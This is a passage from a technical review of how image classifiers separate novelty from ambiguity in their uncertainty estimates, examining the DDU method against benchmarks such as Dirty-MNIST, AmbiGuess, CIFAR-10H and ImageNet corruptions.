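
Research on related Gaussian scores also suggests that small choices in the fitting can greatly affect detection. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several ways of fitting Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For near novelty, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 84.3, about four points below the network's top softmax probability, while a more flexible Gaussian mixture reached 90.4, two points above the softmax. For far novelty, the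 mixture reached 92.9, compared with 89.7 for the Mahalanobis detector and 91.8 for the softmax. The mixture's results are close to DDU's in *probly*, though the two methods are not identical.

On ImageNet, rescaling the features may help. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, results for the Mahalanobis distance varied most at this scale. It divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, so that only the direction matters. This was the best method in 30 of 44 cases across a wide range of architectures and training methods, often by a large margin. The same step would be easy to add to DDU, but these results don't show how much DDU would gain, because they are for the Mahalanobis distance.

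DDU can also do badly with other kinds of data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested it on brain-computer interfaces, which classify brain activity recorded while people imagine moving. DDU's average score over several datasets was 0.066 below the softmax's and 0.089 below a deep ensemble's. It was slightly above DUQ's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

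### What an AUROC of 84 or 91 means in use

AUROCs in the eighties can sound better than they are. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a second measure alongside the AUROC, which fixes one kind of error at 5% and gives the rate of the other. The two kinds are flagging a familiar picture and missing a novel one. For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, the results were:

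| Novel pictures | AUROC | Other error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 52.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 84.8 | 47.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 84.9 | 47.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.1 | 27.3% |
| SVHN | 91.2 | 26.0% |
| Textures | 92.7 | 27.9% |

A detector with an AUROC of 84 can therefore misclassify half of one group while misclassifying only 5% of the other. DDU's error rates would differ, but its AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are mostly around 90, so its error rate there is probably substantial too. On near-novel ImageNet pictures, where DDU's AUROC was 68, the density score alone would be a poor basis for rejecting inputs.

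### The cost compared with an ensemble

In the *probly* experiments, a single network took about 30 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, and an ensemble of ten took about five hours. On ImageNet, the single network took about three hours and the ensemble about 25 hours. Fitting DDU's Gaussians adds one pass, which is little compared with the 350 epochs Mukhoti and colleagues used to train their CIFAR networks.

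Spectral normalisation also slows training. Manchingal timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. A hundred epochs took 85 minutes for a plain network, 244 for DDU and 427 for an ensemble of five. In this test, DDU saved less than half of the ensemble's training time, though it might be expected to save four fifths because it trains one network instead of five.

In the same comparison, inference took 1.9 milliseconds per picture for the plain network, 59 for DDU and 13,164 for the ensemble. Five passes of 1.9 milliseconds take less than 10 milliseconds, so the ensemble's time must include a large overhead beyond the arithmetic. DDU's time probably does too, since scoring a picture against ten Gaussians with 2,048 features takes about 42 million operations, around a hundredth of a ResNet-50's forward pass. Mukhoti and colleagues found DDU about as fast as a plain network, which is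 more plausible for a small number of classes.

With many classes, the Gaussians themselves become expensive. A covariance matrix for D features has D² entries, and DDU needs one matrix per class:

| Training data and network | Weights in one network | Entries in the covariance matrices |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 4.1 million |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 41 million |
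| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 4.2 billion |

On CIFAR-10, the matrices add about a ninth to the network's storage. On CIFAR-100, they more than double it, though the total is still less than half of what five networks need. On ImageNet, they take up about 17 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, over 30 times as much as five ResNet-50s. Because the matrices are symmetric, it is possible to store only half of each, but that still takes more than 8 gigabytes.

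Scoring a picture against a thousand such matrices takes about 4.2 billion operations, roughly as many as the forward pass. DDU would need about twice the computation of a plain network, which is still less than an ensemble of five networks needs. A single covariance matrix shared by all classes would cut the storage to 4.2 million entries, but separate matrices gave a better density score in most of Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR tests.

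## Does the split hold on artificially ambiguous digits?

Testing whether two scores separate novelty from ambiguity requires familiar pictures that are truly ambiguous, but standard datasets contain few. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, looked for some in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They examined the 300 test pictures, out of 10,000, with the highest softmax entropy and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. Most of the others were ordinary digits that were hard for the network to classify, or shapes that weren't valid digits.

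Mukhoti and colleagues therefore generated ambiguous digits artificially.

### Building Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from that code. They blended the codes of two MNIST digits and decoded the result. Blending a 4 with a 9, for example, can produce a half-closed numeral.

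Each label is a sample from the class probabilities of an ensemble of existing digit classifiers. If the ensemble assigned a blended digit probabilities of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9, ten samples would yield about six 4s and four 9s.

Some blends don't look like any digit. To remove these, Mukhoti and colleagues filtered the pictures by the ensemble's mutual information, which is high when its members' predictions differ. They then sampled the remaining pictures class by class to keep a wide range of softmax entropies. The result is Ambiguous-MNIST, which is mixed 1:1 with MNIST to make Dirty-MNIST, with 120,000 training pictures and 20,000 test pictures.

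The 60,000 ambiguous training examples are 6,000 distinct pictures with ten labels each, according to the notes to the downloadable package, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST* by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues. The package adds slight random noise to every copy so that methods for selecting pictures can't simply discard the duplicates.

Repeating each picture under several labels makes it ambiguous for training purposes, because the network is trained to classify the same shape as both a 4 and a 9. But the labels come from an earlier ensemble of networks rather than from people, so a classifier that does well on them has learned to reproduce that ensemble's uncertainty.

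### Digits against clothing

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested them on novel inputs from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. One of the networks, LeNet, is a small early convolutional network. The table gives, as percentages, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits (clear and ambiguous together) and the expected calibration error (ECE) on the digits.

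| Network | Density score | Softmax entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 71.41 | 84.23 | 2.22 |
| VGG-16 | 89.01 | 84.04 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 99.91 | 83.01 | 2.34 |

The ResNet-18's density score has an AUROC of 99.91, so it ranks fewer than one in a thousand pairs of clothing and digit images the wrong way round. Half of the test digits are ambiguous, so even if the score separated clothing from clear digits perfectly, its AUROC for clothing against ambiguous digits would have to be at least 99.8 to give that average. In this test, then, DDU's density score almost never rates an ambiguous digit as more novel than an item of clothing.

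Softmax entropy is much worse, though better than chance. By the same calculation, its AUROC for clothing against ambiguous digits must be at least 66 to 68, so clothing usually had higher entropy than even the ambiguous digits. But the two distributions overlap too heavily for any entropy threshold to separate them cleanly.

The comparison included no ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so it can't show whether the normalisation helped. Results from Weiss and colleagues suggest that it may not be needed for this task. They used four ordinary architectures, including a simple convolutional network and one built on a ResNet-50, and measured the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of the training images in its predicted class. The average AUROC for telling clothing from clear digits was 98, so none of the four can have scored much below 90. An autoencoder that didn't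 use the classifier scored 100. Clothing looks so unlike handwriting that detecting it is a weak test of any novelty score.

### What calibration error misses

Mukhoti and colleagues use expected calibration error (ECE) to measure the quality of the ambiguity score. They take the networks' low ECE, just over 2 points for all three, as evidence that the softmax captures ambiguity well.

But a low ECE doesn't show that entropy is higher for the more ambiguous pictures. Suppose half the digits are clear and the other half are evenly split between two labels. A network that gives its top class a probability of 0.75 and one other class 0.25 on every picture could be right about all the clear digits and half of the ambiguous ones, or 75% overall. Its ECE would then be zero, but its entropy would be 0.81 bits on every picture, so entropy couldn't be used to separate the clear digits from the ambiguous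 ones.

The histograms that Mukhoti and colleagues published are better evidence, since they show higher entropies for ambiguous digits than for clear ones. A still better test would compare each picture's softmax entropy with the entropy of its label distribution. The online documentation by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues describes a version of Ambiguous-MNIST that supplies the necessary class probabilities for each picture instead of sampled labels.

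### Later tests on Dirty-MNIST

Other researchers have since adopted the dataset, including Klein (2025) in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it the "primary community standard" for evaluating the two uncertainties in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Running such a network many times with different sampled weights gives an expected entropy and a mutual information, as with an ensemble.

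Borras and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and drew 100 sets of weights for each test picture. The AUROC was 97.0 for telling ambiguous digits from clear ones and 84.7 for telling clothing from both kinds of digit. Mukhoti and colleagues did not report an AUROC for clear against ambiguous digits, so the 97.0 is useful evidence that entropy can separate them. The 84.7 is well below DDU's 99.91, but the networks are too different to compare the methods fairly.

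The AUROC for clothing also seems unstable. Borras and colleagues, who were studying how coarsely a computer can store the weights, found that it rose from 84.7 to 93.1 when they stored the parameters of the weight distributions with three bits each. It fell to 77.9 when they instead rounded the sampled weights to three bits. There is no obvious reason why coarser storage should help, so some of this variation may come from chance differences between training runs. The separation also depended on the activation function. In a seven-bit version of the network, clothing and ambiguous digits overlapped strongly with ReLUs but separated well with SoftPlus, a smooth alternative.

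Deep ensembles also have trouble with Dirty-MNIST. Steger and colleagues found that an ensemble's aleatoric score was high for both ambiguous digits and clothing, which made the two hard to tell apart. Their method trains several output layers on one shared network and encourages their predictions to differ. It gave clothing a higher epistemic score and separated it better from the ambiguous digits.

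### Choosing which pictures to label

Active learning offers a more practical test. An engineer starts with a few labelled pictures and a large unlabelled pool, uses a score to choose which pictures a person should label next, retrains the network, and repeats. The network should learn more from novel pictures than from ambiguous ones, since more labels can't resolve ambiguity. A score that mixes novelty with ambiguity should therefore waste labels when the pool contains many ambiguous pictures.

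Mukhoti and colleagues first used a pool of ordinary MNIST digits. They started with 20 labelled digits, added the five highest-scoring digits from this pool in each round, and stopped at 300. The networks were ResNet-18s, and the ensembles had three members. The table shows how many labels it took to reach 90% test accuracy with each score.

| Score used to choose pictures | Labels needed |
|---|---|
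| Ensemble, mutual information | 155 |
| DDU density score | 160 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 185 |
| Softmax entropy | 245 |

The density score needed about a third fewer labels than softmax entropy. It almost matched the ensemble's mutual information with a third of the training, since the ensemble retrains three networks after every round. On CIFAR-10, where Mukhoti and colleagues started with 1,000 labels and added 500 per round up to 20,000, DDU again clearly beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

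The results on these pools show that the density score is useful for choosing pictures, but the pools contain too few ambiguous pictures to show whether it avoids them. To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool of 1,000 clean MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. They again started with 20 clean digits, added five per round, and measured accuracy on ordinary MNIST test digits. The density score reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy peaked at about 50%. The density score and the ensemble's mutual information also did much better than SNGP, DUQ and the density score of a VGG-16. The ensemble's predictive entropy, which mixes the two uncertainties, fell further behind DDU as the training set grew.

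This is good evidence that softmax entropy is a poor guide when ambiguous pictures are common. It is weaker evidence that the density score measures novelty alone, for several reasons:

- The published comparison has no random selection. Only one picture in 61 is clean, so random choice would add fewer than five clean digits in 280 picks, but we don't know what accuracy that would give.
- The initial 20 digits are all clean, so the ambiguous pictures start out novel as well. A good novelty score should select some of them at first and then stop. The published curves show only accuracy, not how many clean digits each score selected.
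- The package notes advise adding at least ten pictures per round, because each ambiguous picture appears ten times. With five per round, a score could spend an entire round on noisy copies of one blend. This could account for part of softmax entropy's poor result, since copies of an ambiguous picture should all have high entropy.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) objects more generally that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty tend to be correlated, so the difference in performance between two ways of choosing pictures is an unreliable measure of how well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Choosing pictures by a score can yield useful ones even if the score partly reflects ambiguity.

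The experiments also show that the density score can be useful when there are far too few examples to determine the Gaussians. With 300 labelled digits, each class has about 30 pictures, while a ResNet-18 computes 512 features for each picture. The score then mostly measures how far a picture's features lie outside the few directions in which the class's labelled examples vary. This apparently ranks pictures well enough to choose among them, even though the densities themselves depend heavily on the small constant added to the variances.

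### Growing the training set

By definition, more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues checked whether their two scores behave this way by training spectrally normalised ResNet-18s on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They averaged each score over the test set and compared it with the mutual information of a five-model ensemble trained on the same data.

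| Training set | Pictures per class | Softmax entropy | Log-density | Ensemble mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 120 | 0.74 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 240 | 0.66 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 1,200 | 0.83 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.32 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.23 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.27 | −325 | 0.048 |

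As predicted, the log-density rises with every increase in data, while softmax entropy goes down and then up. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the entropy as roughly constant, although its highest value exceeds its lowest by 26% on Dirty-MNIST and 38% on CIFAR-10.

They also report that the negative log-density correlates strongly with the ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is computed from only the three averages in the table. With three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 40% of the time for 0.81 and 19% for 0.96. The correlations therefore add almost nothing to the observation that both quantities moved in the expected direction.

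The densities for the two smallest Dirty-MNIST sets are also implausible as measures of novelty. An average log-density of −2.7 × 10¹⁴ would put these test digits about 23 million standard deviations from the nearest class mean, yet they come from the same source as the training digits. Probably 120 or 240 pictures per class are too few for 512 features. The density becomes reasonable at 1,200 pictures per class, the only size of the three that exceeds the number of features.

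This explanation may be incomplete. The smallest CIFAR-10 set also has fewer pictures per class (500) than features, but its average log-density is only −1,715. It is short by a dozen or so directions rather than hundreds, and the constant added to the variances may also have been different.

The rows are also hard to compare because each comes from a different network, and log-density depends on the scale of a network's features. Doubling all 512 features spreads the same pictures over a larger space and lowers every log-density by 512 × log 2, or 355. Shrinking the features by a factor of 15 would by itself produce the entire rise on CIFAR-10, from −1,715 to −325. A change that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Comparing the densities of test pictures with those of held-out novel pictures within each network would avoid the problem.

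### A second set of ambiguous digits

Weiss and colleagues criticise Ambiguous-MNIST as circular because Mukhoti and colleagues selected its pictures using mutual information and softmax entropy, two of the scores that researchers use the dataset to evaluate. These pictures may be unusually easy to identify as ambiguous with similar scores, or unusually hard with different ones.

The filter discards pictures with high mutual information, which is supposed to indicate novelty. It therefore removes not only meaningless blends but also blends that are both ambiguous and novel, which matter for testing the split. The remaining pictures are ambiguous ones that an ensemble scored as familiar.

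Weiss and colleagues also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous pictures have unambiguous labels. This may be partly because Mukhoti and colleagues wanted to keep a wide range of entropies. If an ensemble gives a picture a 95% probability of being a 4, for example, ten sampled labels will all be 4s about 60% of the time.

Their alternative, AmbiGuess, generates pictures without using any classifier's uncertainty. For each pair of digits, they trained separate autoencoders whose codes form two clusters with a gap between them, then decoded codes from the gap into pictures. The part of each autoencoder that learns to recognise the two clusters gives the probability of each digit. In a review of 300 of these pictures, only a few were clearly unambiguous or invalid.

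Networks trained on both clean and ambiguous digits matched the label with their top choice on 53% of the AmbiGuess test pictures, and with one of their top two choices on 98%. This is close to what a perfect classifier would achieve on pictures split evenly between two digits. On Ambiguous-MNIST, the figures were 72% and 91%.

Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 scores on networks trained this way, including softmax entropy and the Mahalanobis distance of a picture's features, which is close to the density score. They did not test DDU. The table gives the AUROC in percent for telling each group from clear digits, averaged over four architectures. The ensemble had 20 members.

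| Score | Ambiguous digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 97 | 79 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 84 | 88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31 | 98 |

These results are probably the best independent support for using two scores. Softmax entropy was much better at detecting ambiguity, and Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting novelty. The pattern was the same when the networks were trained on clothing and digits were the novel pictures. Softmax entropy then scored 92 on ambiguity and 74 on novelty, while Mahalanobis distance scored 32 and 95. Mutual information, which is supposed to ignore ambiguity, detected ambiguous digits almost as well as it detected novel clothing.

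A score unrelated to ambiguity would have an AUROC of 50 in the first column. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 31, so ambiguous digits usually looked *more* familiar than clear ones. One possible reason is that autoencoders tend to produce smooth, typical shapes, while real handwriting has more quirks. This is the opposite of mistaking an ambiguous input between two class means for a novel one. It causes no false alarms, but it suggests that feature distances depend partly on how an image was made.

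Softmax entropy ranked the ambiguous digits well but overestimated how ambiguous they were. A picture split evenly between two digits has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The average softmax entropy on AmbiGuess pictures was 1.22, higher than either value, so the networks must also have given some probability to other digits.

### Crossing ambiguity with novelty

A stronger test would vary ambiguity and novelty independently. Clothing can't serve as the novel group, because a shoe has no correct digit and is therefore neither a clear digit nor an ambiguous one. The novel pictures should be digits of an unfamiliar kind, such as black digits on white for a network trained on white digits on black:

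| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | ordinary MNIST digits | MNIST digits with inverted colours |
| Ambiguous | blends like those in the training set | the same blends with inverted colours |

If the density score measures novelty alone, it should fall from the left column to the right and be about the same in both rows. Softmax entropy should be higher in the bottom row than in the top one, at least for familiar pictures.

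The change that makes a picture novel must not also make it more ambiguous. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* raises this problem with image corruptions such as JPEG artefacts, which might make the labels more random or only make the pictures harder to classify. Heavy blurring would have the same problem, since it can make a clear 4 look like a possible 9. Inverting the colours avoids this because it leaves the digit's shape intact.

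Weiss and colleagues also tested softmax entropy on pictures that were both ambiguous and novel, by showing AmbiGuess pictures to networks trained only on clean digits. The average entropy fell from 1.22 to 0.73, and the share of pictures whose label was among the network's top two choices fell from 98% to 64%. Softmax entropy therefore underestimates ambiguity of a kind missing from training. DDU would not use the entropy of these pictures if their density were low enough, but Weiss and colleagues did not report feature distances for this case.

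Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a similar failure in networks that predict a number instead of a class. They trained networks on a curve whose random noise grew steadily for inputs from 0 to 10, then tested them on inputs from 10 to 15, where the noise would keep growing by the same formula. An ensemble's estimate of the noise stayed constant there, although a single network's estimate kept rising.

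No one seems to have tested DDU on all four combinations. AmbiGuess would also allow a harder test, because its images come from known pairs of digits. An experimenter could train a network on blends of every pair except 3 and 8, then check whether feature density is low for blends of 3 and 8 but high for familiar blends and clear 3s and 8s.

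## Does the split hold on natural images that people label differently?

The labels of artificially ambiguous digits come from neural networks, so they can't show whether a classifier's uncertainty matches what people see. Photographs labeled by many people provide an independent check. If 50 people label a small, blurry picture of an animal and 30 choose "deer" while 20 choose "horse", the picture is ambiguous to people.

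The usual measure of this disagreement is the entropy of the votes. A 30–20 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, a 45–5 split has 0.47, and a unanimous vote has 0. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) divides this entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes, so that the maximum is always 1.

Two relabelled datasets are common in this research. CIFAR-10H has new labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with at least 50 votes per image. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives the average vote entropy as 0.17, well below the entropy of an even split between two classes, so CIFAR-10 contains only a little ambiguity. ImageNet-ReaL has new labels for 50,000 ImageNet images in a thousand classes.

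### What the votes measure

Votes are an imperfect measure of ambiguity because people can also disagree out of ignorance. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) notes that votes capture total human uncertainty, but argues that ignorance should play little part for pictures of everyday objects such as cars and aeroplanes. This is plausible for CIFAR-10 but less so for ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds that most people can't tell apart.

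In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong and colleagues raise a similar objection about photographs of faces. People may disagree about an expression because the expression itself is ambiguous, or because the details that would settle it are hard to find. In the second case, a network trained on more data might learn to find them.

*probly* avoids the problem by treating annotators as part of the process that produces the labels. If people choose at random among three breeds when labeling a terrier, a network trained on their labels can't predict the next label, regardless of why they disagree. But this works only if the training labels come from a similar process, and the CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL labels were both collected after the original training labels.

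The number of votes also matters. Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a deer. Five voters would all agree about 59% of the time, and their votes would then have zero entropy, but fifty would all agree only about 0.5% of the time. Several relabelled datasets have just four to six votes per picture, so some of their apparently clear pictures are ambiguous.

### Four conditions for a pair of scores

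In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) give two requirements for separate measures of ambiguity and novelty. Each score should rise with the quantity it is meant to measure and carry little information about the other quantity.

Most tests check only the first two conditions, which a single score can satisfy. An ensemble's predictive entropy, for example, includes both kinds of uncertainty, so it tends to rise with either and could meet both conditions if used as both measures.

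Mucsányi and colleagues measured ambiguity by the entropy of the human votes and compared it with each score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the pictures in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For novelty, they mixed clean photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones and computed the AUROC for telling them apart. The corruptions came from ImageNet-C, which applies changes such as noise, blur and JPEG artefacts at five levels of severity. The main test used level two, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 27%.

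Pictures with unanimous votes are all tied at zero disagreement, so the highest possible rank correlation is below 1. It would be about 0.94 if half the pictures were tied and about 0.70 if four fifths were. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore be closer to the maximum than it seems.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The benchmark covers nineteen methods. Seven produce a score directly from one network: a plain classifier, temperature scaling, DUQ, DDU, the Mahalanobis detector, and two methods that train an extra output to predict the network's loss or whether its answer is correct. The other twelve produce a range of possible predictions for each image. They include deep ensembles, SNGP, and MC dropout, which runs one network many times with different units switched off at random.

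For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs with each method. The plain classifier reached 78.5% accuracy. They left out DUQ because it ran into memory and stability problems. For CIFAR-10, they trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks from scratch, using 250 epochs for DDU and 200 for most other methods. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

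There are many ways to reduce a range of predictions to a single number, so they tried up to fourteen formulas per method and used whichever did best on each task. For DDU, they used the density score to detect corrupted photographs and the best score computed from the network's outputs for every other task. The main results therefore don't show whether DDU meets one of the four conditions, that its density score contains no information about ambiguity.

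### DDU's density score came last

On ImageNet, DDU was the worst of the eighteen methods at detecting corrupted photographs. Its AUROC was 67.5, so it ranked about a third of clean-corrupted pairs in the wrong order. The Mahalanobis detector did best, and even the plain classifier's outputs did better than DDU.

No method stood out at measuring ambiguity. Almost all had rank correlations with human disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was the Mahalanobis detector, whose score was uncorrelated with disagreement, which is an advantage for a novelty score.

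The more interesting results concern pairs of scores. For all twelve methods that produce a range of predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues split the predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information, then correlated the two parts across the ImageNet photographs:

| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Expected entropy and mutual information, twelve methods | 0.78 to 0.99 |
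| Human disagreement and the methods' own novelty estimates | at most 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis score and the plain classifier's uncertainty | 0.15 |

The middle row estimates how much correlation is unavoidable, using novelty estimates from a different formula, the Bregman decomposition. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so networks train on fewer of them, and even perfect scores for novelty and ambiguity would be somewhat correlated. But this imbalance can't explain correlations of 0.78 or more.

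The two parts of the entropy were also poorly separated, since each picked up what the other was meant to measure. Expected entropy, which should ignore novelty, was almost always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted photographs. Mutual information was notably good at predicting human disagreement.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis score and the plain classifier make a better pair because they measure the two uncertainties at different points in the network. Expected entropy and mutual information are both computed from the same class probabilities, so they are less able to vary independently. This supports the central idea of DDU, which also measures novelty from the features and ambiguity from the output, even though DDU's density score did badly.

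The pair still fails one of the four conditions, because the plain classifier's uncertainty carries information about novelty. It rises on corrupted photographs and detects them better than DDU's density does. This matters less than the reverse failure would, because DDU uses the entropy only after the density score has accepted a picture. A novelty score that rose with ambiguity would reject ambiguous pictures before the entropy could identify them.

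DDU was also slow on ImageNet. An average forward pass took 2.4 seconds per batch, compared with 0.06 for the plain classifier and 0.48 for an ensemble of five. With a thousand classes, evaluating the Gaussians evidently added more time than using a single network saved.

### The CIFAR-10 results

The Mahalanobis detector was again by far the best at detecting corrupted photographs on CIFAR-10, but the order of the other methods changed. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked every combination of method and formula on both datasets, and the two rankings correlated at 0.37 for detecting corruption and only 0.08 for predicting human disagreement. DDU's last place on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how it ranks on CIFAR-10. Their appendix plots DDU's CIFAR-10 scores without giving the values.

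The rankings of ambiguity scores are almost uncorrelated, partly because the two sets of votes were collected differently. On CIFAR-10, the method that predicts whether the network's answer is correct matched human disagreement best. Loss prediction and SWAG, which averages over several versions of a network's weights, were also among the best, although both did worse than the plain classifier on ImageNet.

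The entropy split also fails on CIFAR-10, where expected entropy and mutual information had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods, higher than on ImageNet.

### Why did two similar scores do so differently?

DDU came last on ImageNet and the Mahalanobis detector came first, although both measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training classes.

The Mahalanobis detector had an unfair advantage because Mucsányi and colleagues trained its layer weights on ImageNet-C corruptions of severity two, the same kind it then had to detect. They trained no other method on corrupted images. At severity three, deep ensembles and shallow ensembles (one network with several output layers) overtook it. At severities four and five, it did worse than the plain classifier, although those corruptions should be easier to detect.

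This explains why the Mahalanobis detector ranked first, but not why DDU ranked below the plain classifier, which had no such help. The choice of layer may matter, since DDU uses only the last layer before the output. A network that learns to recognise a dog in poor light or slightly out of focus has to discard some of the information about light and focus, and the last layer should retain the least of that information.

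*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers some support for this. It fitted Gaussians to features from an intermediate layer of networks without spectral normalisation. On digits and clothing, the density of these features separated familiar from novel pictures as well as the last layer of a spectrally normalised network did. In VGG-16, the densities of the two groups overlapped at the last layer but were clearly separated at the intermediate layer. Using an intermediate layer might help DDU with corrupted photographs, but that experiment didn't include any.

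Another likely cause is that ImageNet has fewer training images per class than a ResNet-50 has features. Clean test images will differ from the class mean even in directions where the training images don't vary, so clean and corrupted images may both get extremely low densities, and noise may hide the difference between them. The Mahalanobis detector avoids this by sharing its covariance matrices across classes.

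But in the *probly* benchmark, the same shortage hurt DDU only on near novelty, so it may matter most when the change is subtle, as with mild corruption.

The training settings could also have hurt DDU. Mucsányi and colleagues chose each method's learning rate and weight decay by how well the method predicted the network's mistakes on clean pictures, a task density scores are not designed for. Spectral normalisation also had only the 50 epochs of further training to shape the features.

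A simple experiment could distinguish between the main explanations. It would fit the last-layer features of one trained ResNet-50 once with separate covariance matrices and once with a shared one, without corrupted examples. If the shared matrix did much better, the shortage of pictures would be the main problem. If both did badly, the choice of layer would be the more likely cause.

### Is a mildly corrupted photograph novel?

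DDU's last place also matters less if mild corruption is a poor test of novelty. A slightly blurred picture of a dog still belongs to a class in the training data, and the classifier usually labels it correctly. The picture is novel in that few training pictures have that kind of blur, and training on more of them would reduce the network's uncertainty. But it differs from the training data much less than a picture of a shoe differs from a training set of digits.

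As with digits, heavy blur can make a clear photograph ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues use the human votes only up to corruption severity two, because people might vote differently on more heavily corrupted versions. De Jong and colleagues are more sceptical, and argue that no one can guarantee that even a mild corruption affects only novelty.

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) fits a single Gaussian to a network's features and treats a large Mahalanobis distance as a sign of *aleatoric* uncertainty, because blur, noise and occlusion increase it. DDU would treat the same distance as a sign of novelty. Neither interpretation is right for every image, since the distance measures only how unusual the features are. More data would help only if the corruption has left enough information to choose a label.

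Pictures of new classes avoid this problem because none of the familiar labels is correct for them. De Jong and colleagues tested such pictures by leaving one class at a time out of training. For a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting the missing class was 70.1 with mutual information and 68.9 with expected entropy, so the two parts of the entropy were almost interchangeable here too. De Jong and colleagues suspect that feature collapse is the cause.

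### The same test on faces

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) ran a similar two-way test on photographs of facial expressions. They used FERPlus, a dataset with ten votes per face across eight emotions. They fine-tuned five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and split the ensemble's entropy in the usual way. They also trained one network to predict the distribution of votes instead of the most popular label.

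The first two columns of results below show how well each score predicts disagreement between voters, and the last shows the AUROC for detecting corrupted photographs.

| Score | Correlation with disagreement | AUROC, high disagreement | AUROC, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, expected entropy | 0.657 | 89.7 | 58.7 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.586 | 86.1 | 59.9 |
| Network trained on votes | 0.671 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

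Each part of the ensemble's entropy is slightly better at its own task, and Inoshita and Ueno consider this a useful, if incomplete, separation. But mutual information is far better at finding ambiguous faces than corrupted ones, which is a serious fault in a novelty score. It did better on 176 pictures that showed no face, with an AUROC of 75.4.

The network trained on votes did best on ambiguity and was close to chance on corruption, which is how an ambiguity score should behave under the four conditions. Inoshita and Ueno treat the corruption result as a weakness because the network can't detect novel inputs by itself. Its score might still work better alongside a density score than ordinary softmax entropy does, if it is practical to collect several votes for each training picture. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* found that ambiguity estimates on CIFAR-10H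 became more accurate when more labels per picture were available for calibration.

### Changing noise and data separately

Votes and corruptions can both mix the two kinds of uncertainty, so de Jong and colleagues instead alter the training set and see how the scores change.

In one experiment, they train networks on 1% to 100% of the data. Less data should raise only the novelty score. In the other, they randomly swap the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples. This should raise only the ambiguity score, because the pictures stay the same. They call a score consistent if it responds to the change it is meant to measure, and orthogonal if it doesn't respond to the other change.

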